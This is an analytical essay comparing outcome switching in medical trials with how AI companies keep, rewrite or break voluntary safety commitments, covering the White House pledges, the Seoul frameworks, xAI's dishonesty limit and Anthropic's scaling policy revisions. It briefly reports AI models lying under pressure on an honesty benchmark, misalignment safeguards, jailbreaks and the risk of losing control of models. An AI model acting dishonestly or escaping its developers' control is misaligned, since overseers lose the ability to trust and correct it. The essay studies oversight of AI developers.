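Registration also lets outsiders check for outcome switching, which can make a useless drug look effective. If a trial of such a drug measures 12 independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a falsely significant result, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. A team that can choose its outcomes after seeing the results can present that one as the finding.

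In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. All five journals were listed as CONSORT endorsers. The team looked in each paper for the outcomes planned in a protocol dated before the trial began or, if none was available, in the trial registry. As CONSORT allows, they accepted any change that the paper declared. Checking each trial took between one and seven hours.

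Only nine of the 67 trials reported their outcomes correctly. The papers included 365 new outcomes without declaring them as new, an average of 5.4 per trial. The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the other 58 trials.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Secondary outcomes correctly reported | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 31% | 5 of 5 |
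| *The BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 72% | 2 of 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 70% | 0 of 11 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 65% | 16 of 20 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*) | 22 | 96% | 47% | 0 of 20 |

The figure of 58 out of 67 comes from a strict standard. One undeclared secondary outcome was enough to prompt a letter, and the team counted each measurement time as a separate outcome. On a narrower test, 13 of the 67 trials left out at least one planned primary outcome. The count seems reliable, since the team published its coding sheets and the feedback revealed two errors among 756 discrepancies.

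The journals published 23 of the 58 letters, 18 in print and five only online. *The Lancet* printed 16, after an average of 150 days. *The BMJ* also formally corrected one trial.

*JAMA*'s editors defended themselves by saying that inaccurate registry entries were a matter for the people who run the registries. This is partly fair, since registry entries can be vague, and one trial had a different set of planned outcomes in each of two registries and its protocol. But readers of such a paper still need to know that the plans conflict. Editors at *JAMA* and *NEJM* also cited lack of space, which is hard to reconcile with the space their papers gave to new outcomes.

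The editors of *Annals* wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship", and that the discrepancies did not change how anyone should interpret the trials. They were right that a plan can turn out to be bad, but the letters objected only to undeclared changes. Switching outcomes can also do harm. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review that included eight studies of how switching affects statistical significance. In those studies, switching favoured significant results in half the trials.

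*NEJM* replied that it did "not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT". Yet it had the best record on primary outcomes, and a protocol from before the trial was available for 19 of its 22 papers. Its listing as an endorser was a poor guide to its practice. A post on the BioMed Central blog points out that when *NEJM* first endorsed CONSORT in 2004, its instructions told authors that they "should" provide the checklist's information. By the time of the post, the word was "may", and it was unclear when the journal had changed it. An AI company that writes its own safety framework can weaken the wording in the same way.

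The trial teams were no more receptive. In a companion paper, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed replies from 20 teams and found inaccurate or problematic statements in nearly all of them. One team argued that it had fixed its outcomes before unblinding the data, which is later than CONSORT requires. Others asked readers to trust that they had not meant to manipulate anything. Goldacre and colleagues were judging replies to their own criticism, so their label of "rhetoric" deserves some caution, but the misreadings of CONSORT are easy to verify.

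*NEJM* also argued that interested readers could compare a paper with its protocol and registry entry. Each comparison takes one to seven hours, so few readers will do it. The journal published 22 trials in those six weeks, so it would have needed between four and 26 hours a week to do the comparisons itself.

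## The 2023 White House commitments

The COMPare team could check each trial paper against a plan the trial's researchers had filed beforehand. AI companies had no comparable registry in 2023, so anyone checking their promises had to rely on what the companies chose to publish about themselves. The most detailed checks of this kind cover a set of promises that companies made at the White House that year.

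### What the companies signed

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments, set out in full in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised to red-team their models, which means having people attack them to find dangerous behaviour, and to share information about risks with each other and with governments. They promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, make AI-generated images and sound identifiable, and publish reports on what new models can and cannot do. Finally, they promised to research societal risks such as bias, and to build AI that helps with problems like climate change and cancer.

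Eight more companies joined in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple signed in July 2024, which brought the total to 16.

Some of the wording is fairly exact. Reports on new models, for example, should include the safety evaluations the company ran and the results of adversarial testing. Other parts commit a company to very little. The signatories "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" and to "protecting children", with no indication of what would count as doing either. The commitments had no deadlines and no minimum amount of testing, and nobody had the job of checking whether companies kept them.

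Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies had not explained how test results would affect whether they released a model. A company could therefore red-team a model, find that it helps people make weapons, and release it anyway without breaking its red-teaming commitment. The companies also did not promise to label AI-written text or explain how they would decide whether to let the public download a model's weights.

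The July promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market, such as GPT-4. That would probably have exempted most of the companies that joined in September. Their version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covers any model more powerful than the company's own best existing one. Under its new qualifiers, companies need to red-team for the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and may share information only as far as privacy laws and their contracts allow.

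### From eight promises to 30 questions

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. (This is not the Wang whose team surveyed journals' author instructions.) They split the commitments into 30 indicators, using the original wording, and scored each company yes or no on each one, for a total of 480 judgements. They counted only evidence that the company itself had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or news reports.

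One of the three security indicators, for example, is "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it". To score Anthropic, the researchers collected the company's main documents, such as blog posts, model cards and its safety framework. They then asked Perplexity, an AI search service, what Anthropic had done since the start of 2023 that might fit the indicator, and read the pages it linked to. Two of the four researchers independently scored each indicator 0 or 1, giving a source and a quotation, and all four discussed any disagreement. Anthropic scored 0 on this indicator because its safety framework, which the researchers cite as evidence, described tools for managing access but did not specifically state that access to the weights was restricted.

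Anthropic earned the other two security points, one for its cybersecurity practices and one for a programme to detect insider threats, and scored 67% on this commitment. Microsoft and OpenAI also earned two points each, and Amazon and Google earned one each. In total, companies earned 8 of 48 possible points, or 17%.

(The detailed score sheet also gives Palantir all three points, which would raise the average to 23%. This is probably a mistake, because Wang and colleagues list Palantir among the companies at zero and call Anthropic the only one with evidence of an insider-threat programme. Counting Palantir at zero also brings the overall mean close to the 52% in the published abstract. Other parts of the paper have 53% or 54%.)

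The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements (76%), but two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time, since about half the final answers were yes. Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreements largely to the vague wording of the commitments. One changed answer moves a company's score by 3.3 points, so small gaps between companies mean little.

### Scores by commitment

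The average company scored 52%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest with 13%. The table shows the mean score for each commitment, how many companies got full marks and how many got zero.

| Commitment | Mean score | Full marks | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying AI-generated images and sound | 92% | 14 | 1 |
| Public reporting on models | 64% | 1 | 0 |
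| Research on societal risks | 55% | 1 | 0 |
| Sharing information on risks | 53% | 2 | 0 |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 2 | 6 |
| AI for society's greatest challenges | 35% | 0 | 5 |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 3 | 8 |
| Securing model weights | 17% | 0 | 11 |

The 92% average is inflated because Wang and colleagues gave full marks by default to the half of the companies that do not make models that produce images or sound. The other eight averaged 84%, which would still be the highest score in the table. The researchers who scored papers against TRIPOD left out items that did not apply. Doing the same here would lower the overall mean from 52% to about 49%.

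Public reporting is the best commitment to compare with the medical checklists, because it is the only one in which the companies promised to publish anything. They averaged 64% on it, well above the 39% to 44% that strict scorers found for prediction models. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, and 15 listed uses they did not allow. Twelve described limitations and seven discussed societal risks, but only five reported safety evaluations and only five gave the results of adversarial testing. As in papers on prediction models, the companies mostly gave the general description and left out the results that an outsider would need to check it.

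### What a zero can mean

As with any disclosure score, a zero may mean only that a company did not publish what it did. The doubt is greater here because 23 of the 30 indicators cover information the companies never promised to publish. In principle, a company could have kept seven of the eight commitments and scored zero on all seven.

This matters most for security, where companies have good reason not to publish details, since a detailed account of how a company guards its weights would help a thief. The 11 zeros are therefore weak evidence that the weights are unprotected. Some signatories also do little model development, so they may have few weights to guard.

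Wang and colleagues reply that each security indicator was met by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more without weakening their defences. That is convincing for basic facts, since a company can state that only certain staff have access to the weights without explaining how it restricts access. But a score based on such statements would still depend on the company telling the truth.

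The rubric can also be too generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual abuse material there. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even where a company's other behaviour conflicted with them.

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, are another example. Microsoft and OpenAI got full marks for this commitment, and Google and Meta got half. A year after the first signing, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cited Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies, as saying that OpenAI's bounty excluded problems with its models and that Google's, Microsoft's and Meta's excluded jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. OpenAI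 may have widened its programme before Wang and colleagues' cutoff in December, but the other three could have earned their points with the weak programmes he described.

OpenAI scored 100% on red-teaming, but Transformer cites a *Washington Post* article in which an OpenAI whistleblower said the company had squeezed internal testing of GPT-4o into a single week and planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. The rubric excludes such testimony, so a rushed test can earn the same point as a careful one.

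### Cost, secrecy and self-interest

Companies might do best on items that take little effort and reveal little, and some of the results fit this pattern. All 16 companies earned a point by joining a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, which they did through agreements that gave the institute access to their models. Giving officials that access takes more effort and reveals more than joining a consortium.

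Secrecy does not explain the bug bounty scores well. Half the companies scored zero, yet a company has no reason to hide a bounty, because it only works if outsiders know about it. Most of these companies are large enough to afford one, but they may not want to pay for reports about their models' failures. Secrecy does not explain the scores on trust and safety teams either. A company could describe such a team's powers in a paragraph, but only Google and Inflection earned the point.

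Commercial interest seems to explain more. A company that describes a model's abilities is advertising it, and a list of banned uses offers some protection when customers misuse the model. Publishing the results of adversarial tests does neither. Amazon, Google and Meta earned a point for internal red-teaming but none for reporting the results. Amazon described several kinds of red-teaming but left out the findings. Since these companies had already paid for the tests, cost was probably not the obstacle. They may have had good reasons to withhold some results, which the commitment allows for dangerous capabilities when disclosure would be irresponsible.

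This is hard to prove with 30 indicators, especially as nobody rated them for cost, secrecy or commercial value before seeing the scores, which makes it easy to find an explanation that fits. The earlier explanations of why authors report some CONSORT items and not others need the same caution.

### Early and late signatories

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. The first group's extra time can hardly explain the gap, because it was less than two months and both groups had more than 15 months before the cutoff. Apple had only about five months, so lack of time may have contributed to its 13%.

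Wang and colleagues think the July signatories' ordinary business was already closer to the commitments. Six of the seven belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, and averaged 74%. The seventh, Inflection, did not belong to the forum and scored 37%, which is typical of the September group. IBM signed in September and scored 53%. The kind of company therefore seems to matter more than the signing date, though this rests mostly on Inflection's score.

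The comparison also slightly favours forum members, because membership itself earned them two points, one for sharing information with other companies and one for belonging to a body that shares information on risks. Together these add about seven percentage points to a member's score, a fifth of the gap between members and the other ten companies.

None of this shows how much the commitments changed the companies' behavior, because nobody scored the companies before July 2023 and many were already red-teaming their models and publishing model cards. The medical studies had the same difficulty separating the effect of a checklist from the habits of those who adopted it.

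### The companies' own accounts

At least eight of the companies have published accounts of their progress, and Wang and colleagues disagreed with parts of them. Meta claimed to have met the commitment on information sharing by publishing material about its models' abilities and limits. Wang and colleagues counted that as public reporting, and for information sharing they required evidence that a company had shared something beyond what it published. Salesforce said it encouraged outsiders to find flaws, but it did not state that its bug bounty covered its AI systems, so Wang and colleagues gave it no point for this.

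A year after the commitments, journalists at *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the companies gave more evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and investment in safety research than of information sharing or public reporting. The replies broadly agree with the rubric results, but both depend on what the companies chose to disclose.

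Wang and colleagues praised Anthropic for a web page that listed each of its voluntary commitments beside the actions it had taken. Such a page makes it much easier for outsiders to check whether a company has kept its commitments, but the company can edit it at any time, as Anthropic soon did.

### After the change of administration

President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but he did not cancel the companies' commitments, which were separate from the order. The companies had said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. They had not made them conditional on who was president, and had not named anyone to decide when new regulations met that condition.

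Early in 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that Anthropic had removed the White House commitments from its website without an announcement. All Global News' *Anthropic Removes Biden AI Policy Commitments* reports that the company then said it remained committed to them and promised to add a section showing where its work matched them.

In July 2026 Anthropic updated the page. Its sections on risk testing, information sharing and public reporting name other pledges, such as the Seoul commitments and a code of conduct from the G7 group of large economies, but not the White House ones. The page still describes much the same work, including red-teaming, bug bounties and system cards. Anthropic also now states that it checks each user's permission to access its models, which might earn the security point it missed in 2024. The company may well still be keeping its White House commitments,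 though they are now harder to find.

The Trump administration has since sought voluntary promises of its own. In 2026 Trump signed an executive order for the government to vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Participation was voluntary and the details were unfinished, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). The government also used compulsion. In June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, and Anthropic withdrew them from all users for several weeks.

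At the end of September, six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. All but xAI had signed the 2023 commitments. The new plan adds independent audits, which could in principle verify security measures without making them public. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) describes the standards as voluntary, so a company could break its commitment by failing an audit or never arranging one without breaking the law.

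## The Seoul commitments to publish and follow safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies accepted a deadline and promised to stop if a model proved too dangerous. Four more joined later. The 2023 White House commitments had included neither a deadline nor a promise to stop.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025, according to the law firm Freshfields' summary, *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. Under the text in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, the companies would continue to develop and deploy a model only if they judged that the risks left after safeguards would stay below their thresholds.

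However, each company sets its own thresholds, runs its own tests and judges the results. A company that set its thresholds high enough could release almost anything and still technically keep the promise, so the value of the promise depends on what each framework contains.

### Who published a framework

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, before the summit. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three frameworks. By December 2025 there were 12, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Ten came from the original 16 signatories, listed by AGORA, and the other two came from Magic, a developer of coding models, and the chipmaker Nvidia. Even if both were among the four later signatories, eight of the 20 companies had published nothing that METR counted, ten months after the deadline. Williams and Freund still counted 12 frameworks in early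 2026, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI.

xAI (2025) released a draft in February 2025 that it expected to apply only to "future models not currently in development", and promised an update within three months. The update took six. Until then, xAI's published framework covered no model that the company had released or was building.

The Seoul promise to stop covers both development and deployment, but only six of the 12 frameworks METR examined include conditions for halting both. The table also shows the original signatories missing from METR's list.

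| What the framework covered by December 2025 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Halting both development and deployment | Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Halting deployment only | Amazon, Naver, xAI |
| Halting development only | Magic, Nvidia |
| Neither | Cohere |
| No framework on METR's list | IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Ten of the original 16 companies (63%) had published a framework, but only six (38%) had one that fully matched the promise to stop. Even six may be an overcount, since a halting condition can be vague or hedged and still count.

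### How good the frameworks are

Researchers have also graded all 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who in the company is responsible for managing them. The median score was 18%. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%.

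The companies never agreed to meet these criteria, so their scores don't measure adherence the way CONSORT or TRIPOD scores do. A field this young would also struggle to match aviation. But a company that adopted every leading practice already in use at any of the 12 would score 54%, three times the median, so much of the shortfall looks avoidable.

The frameworks' main weakness was vagueness. Many elements were missing or barely specified, and the graders found it hard to predict from a framework what a company would decide, judge whether its planned response would be adequate, or tell afterwards whether it had kept its commitments. METR's comparison also found that only seven of the 12 frameworks include an intention to test models in a way that brings out their full abilities. Without such testing, a company may never find that a model has crossed a threshold.

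### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI's framework was unusual in having numbers that outsiders could check. In the full version, dated 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) set a limit based on MASK, a public benchmark of honesty. MASK compares what a model answers when asked neutrally with what it answers under pressure to lie. A model counts as dishonest on a question if it has a consistent belief and then contradicts it. The framework's condition for deployment was a dishonesty rate of less than one in two, which is lenient, since a model that lied on 49% of the questions would pass.

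Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a rate of 71.9% for a new coding model. The company said it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general-purpose assistant, so the result did "not currently pose serious concerns". It also noted that the model was weaker than its existing model, Grok 4, in areas that could help with weapons or hacking.

The framework's limit had no exception for coding models, and according to the model card, customers could use Grok Code Fast 1 as a general-purpose chat model through xAI's API. xAI had set the limit to reduce the risk of losing control of its models. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, published by the Midas Project, that this risk is if anything greater for a model that acts on its own, as a coding agent does when it edits files.

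xAI did not directly acknowledge a breach, as the critique *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out. Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, concluded from the company's own documents that there had been one.

xAI may have been right that the model was safe to release. If so, the limit was badly chosen, and the company could have added an exception to its framework before the release and explained why. That would have taken a few sentences on its own website.

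Outsiders caught the breach only because the limit was a number on a public test and xAI published the score. The framework's other limit required models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions on an internal test. The model card gives no result for that test, though it reports that the model refused every request in a broader set about serious crimes. This gives companies that want to avoid embarrassment a reason to set fewer limits that outsiders can check.

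According to Gallagher, xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a rate of 49%, just inside the limit. By April 2026 the company was measuring honesty on "a modified version of the MASK dataset" (xAI, *Grok 4.20 Model Card*, 2026). There may be good technical reasons for the modification, but a 50% limit means something different once the questions change. xAI also rewrote the framework in December 2025 to comply with California's new law (xAI, 2025) and published a further revision in June 2026 (xAI, 2026).

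### Disputes over what a framework requires

Gallagher also describes two cases in which a company argued that its framework did not require what critics thought it did. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that, under OpenAI's framework, this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the standard, but argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work independently over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test.

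Outside commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler found the wording clear, but no independent body could settle the question before the release, so OpenAI's reading prevailed.

The other case concerns Google, whose framework provides for new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that it had run further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, which is plausible, but Google has not confirmed it.

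### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to require safeguards for each capability threshold. If a model was about to reach a threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic was to pause development and deployment.

Anthropic's framework always included an exception, which in 2023 covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, broadened it. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic could then lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones, though it would also press the US government to act.

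Anthropic went much further in February 2026 with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations alone. For models that could help expert teams create new biological weapons, the policy recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-resourced groups could not misuse or steal the model. Anthropic itself plans to apply its existing protections to more kinds of misuse.

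Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, according to an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It will delay as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards and it has not yet matched them. Neither promise applies in a close race against a competitor without strong safeguards, when Anthropic would lose the most by pausing. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

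This is hard to reconcile with the Seoul text, which makes no exception for what competitors do. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic could now publish a report concluding that the risk is unacceptably high and still justify releasing the model. The company continues to cite the Seoul commitments on its website.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on what all developers do. If a careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", as Gallagher reports.

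Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives several more reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One is that the old policy discouraged honest assessment. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the upper thresholds, it would have to pause or slow down, at great cost to the business. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant capabilities. He doesn't think the company's calls were unreasonable, but he helped make them.

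He also argues that the upper safeguards were out of reach. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years its models would cross the thresholds requiring those safeguards. Protecting the models from state-backed thieves by then would have meant pausing development, possibly for years, or something close to it. He thinks a public goal works when it is ambitious but achievable. He credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much more resistant to jailbreaks aimed at chemical and biological weapons, because it got many busy teams to make that work a priority.

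Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would have alarmed anyone outside the company. He describes a "grey zone" in which a developer can no longer show that a model is safe, but nobody can show that it is dangerous. Anthropic entered this zone in May 2025, when it strengthened its protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of helping novices make weapons was low. More than nine months later, after considerable work including a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

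### What critics say

Some critics had predicted this. Gallagher quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who wrote in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". She largely accepts that a company that pauses alone will lose ground, but she concludes from this that someone else should write the rules, because competition will weaken any that companies write for themselves.

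Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but became more positive about it. They think it is better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to keep a commitment it would not follow. But they also think that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. In their view, a pause would have been a credible warning, and a report that reached the same conclusion would not cause the same reaction.

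People were still arguing about the change in October 2026, when Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who scrutinises AI companies, included it in a list of complaints about Anthropic. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, defended the change in reply as necessary for flexibility and listed things the company had done for safety at a commercial cost, including delaying the release of its Mythos model. If that is right, a company may hold back a model without having promised to, as well as release one despite a promise not to.

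Neither Karnofsky nor his critics expect a company to pause alone, and this is the point that matters most for a forecast. Karnofsky writes that he does not believe any frontier company will pause or significantly slow development because of a safety framework. That view is convenient for his employer, but he also helped invent these frameworks, and he says a voluntary pause was never one of his main goals for them.

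They disagree about whether the promise did any good in the meantime. Karnofsky thinks most of its force inside Anthropic came from having a public goal that the leadership supported, and that this will continue without the threat of a pause. He calls this an open question.

### The research threshold

The rewrite soon had practical consequences for one of the policy's most important thresholds, which concerns AI that speeds up AI research. The old policy had two levels. A model would reach the lower level when it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and the upper level when it could dramatically accelerate progress.

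On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that its latest model had not reached the lower level, but that ruling out that level was becoming "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped the lower level. The remaining threshold was the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

Anthropic has since redefined that threshold twice. In April it specified that AI must double the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not just researchers' productivity. The policy now gives the example of a normal year in which developers use three times as much computing power and get three times as much out of each unit, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

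In July Anthropic added that steady or slowing progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. For example, if AI tools doubled the speed of research while a chip shortage halved it, the overall pace would be unchanged, so Anthropic would not consider the threshold met. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to detect progress that feeds on itself, and a constant pace may simply stay constant.

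METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) adds that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from figures in the unredacted report, against a threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

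On 10 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, as the policy allows. It judged, with uncertainty, that its newest model had not met the threshold.

According to Karnofsky, crossing the upper research threshold under the old policy would have required a unilateral pause or slowdown. Under the new policy, Anthropic plans to run ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for problems, examine its models for dangerous goals, and publish reports that outsiders review. It also plans to publish a framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

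The old policy might not have led to a pause either. Anthropic could have used its exception for competitors, or concluded that the threshold had not quite been met. The second possibility supports Karnofsky's prediction that being honest about risk would be easier once honesty no longer triggered a pause. Anthropic did make the declaration, less than nine months after it removed the pause requirement.

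### Rewriting a promise instead of breaking it

A company that finds its promise inconvenient can keep it, break it or rewrite it. Breaking it brings bad publicity and, under some laws, a fine. Anthropic can rewrite its Responsible Scaling Policy if its chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose a change and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to help oversee the company. All 12 frameworks on METR's list provide for updates. As long as rewriting a promise does a company less harm than breaking it, clear breaches should be rare, and most will be oversights or disputes over wording. xAI's breach may have been an oversight, since a small amendment beforehand would have prevented it.

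For the same reason, a count of breaches makes companies look more reliable than they are. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed a few minor lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one domain it had not designed its tests for the safety margin the policy required. The new version of the policy extended the testing interval from three months to six and replaced the fixed margin with a looser requirement. Anthropic explained that the short interval led to rushed tests and that nobody could yet estimate the margin with confidence. Both reasons are sensible, but under the new rules the same conduct would no longer count as a lapse.

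Similarly, Anthropic amended its policy in May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter security standard, so that the standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Until then, the only insiders the policy had explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic argued that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. Karnofsky recalls that some people had understood the standard to cover employees with authorised access, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Anthropic thus met the standard partly by deciding which insiders it covered.

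Frequent revision isn't in itself a sign of bad faith, because the technology changes quickly and a bad rule can do harm. By December 2025, OpenAI was on the second version of its framework and Google DeepMind on the third. Anthropic published five versions between February and July 2026, some of them stricter. The April update, for instance, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports. Whether outsiders can see what changed and why matters more than how often a framework changes.

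The same test separates outcome switching from a legitimate change to a trial's plan, and by that standard most of Anthropic's revisions are open. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current and linked to earlier versions and marked-up copies of the changes. The company also keeps its former safety goals online. For example, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) includes a February goal to become better at finding jailbreaks than the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, and notes that the company met it in October, ahead of its January 2027 target.

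Other changes have been much quieter, like the removal of the White House commitments from Anthropic's website. Anthropic made its statement about the research threshold in the second amendment to its share sale filing, and the same amendment dropped a sentence saying that none of its current models exceeded the threshold. Zinner, who compared the three versions of the filing, found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so people who follow the policy page might have missed the change.

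Publishing changes to a safety framework gives the public limited protection. Readers can discount a trial's result if the researchers declare that they changed its main outcome, but a weakened safety rule still applies even if the public objects. Anthropic must publish each new version of its framework no later than the day it takes effect, so it can announce a change and rely on it the same day. Trial registries belong to someone other than the researchers. The nearest equivalent for safety frameworks is the Midas Project's online tracker of changes and violations, but companies don't need its approval to release a model.

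## System cards and other reports on new AI models

Outsiders who want to know whether a company followed its safety framework for a model usually have to start with that model's system card.

Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019 as a standard way to document a machine-learning model. The large companies' versions now cover much more. A typical one describes the model's limitations, its scores on public tests of ability, the results of tests for dangerous skills such as help with biological weapons, and the company's safeguards. Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, publishes its full safety results in separate reports and summarizes them in the card.

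### Who expects a card

Google and several of its competitors have promised three times to report on their new AI models. Nolan and Kahn (2025) quote the wording in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. The companies first made this promise in the White House commitments. In the G7 code of conduct of October 2023, they promised to report what their systems can do and which uses are inappropriate. At Seoul, they also promised to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments and academics help to assess a model's risks.

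None of these passages sets a date. A company that publishes its report a month after launch can argue that it kept its promise, even though people used the model for that month without the report. Leading medical journals won't consider a trial without a registration number, but no comparable rule stops a company from launching a model without a card.

### Late and missing cards in 2025

Early in 2025 OpenAI released its Deep Research model and published the system card weeks later. In late March Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it described as its most capable model yet, without a card. On 2 April a spokesperson told *Fortune* that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but Google had still not published a card a week later.

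Google also did not answer when *Fortune* asked whether British or American government testers had examined the model, though it had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute. The campaign group PauseAI argues in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* that the release broke the Seoul promises. The lateness alone is a debatable breach, since the promises had no deadline. The silence about outside testers is a clearer breach, because the words "if at all" allow a company to have no outside testers but still require it to say so.

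Google eventually published a technical report on the Gemini 2.5 models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), dated 1 August, refers readers to it.

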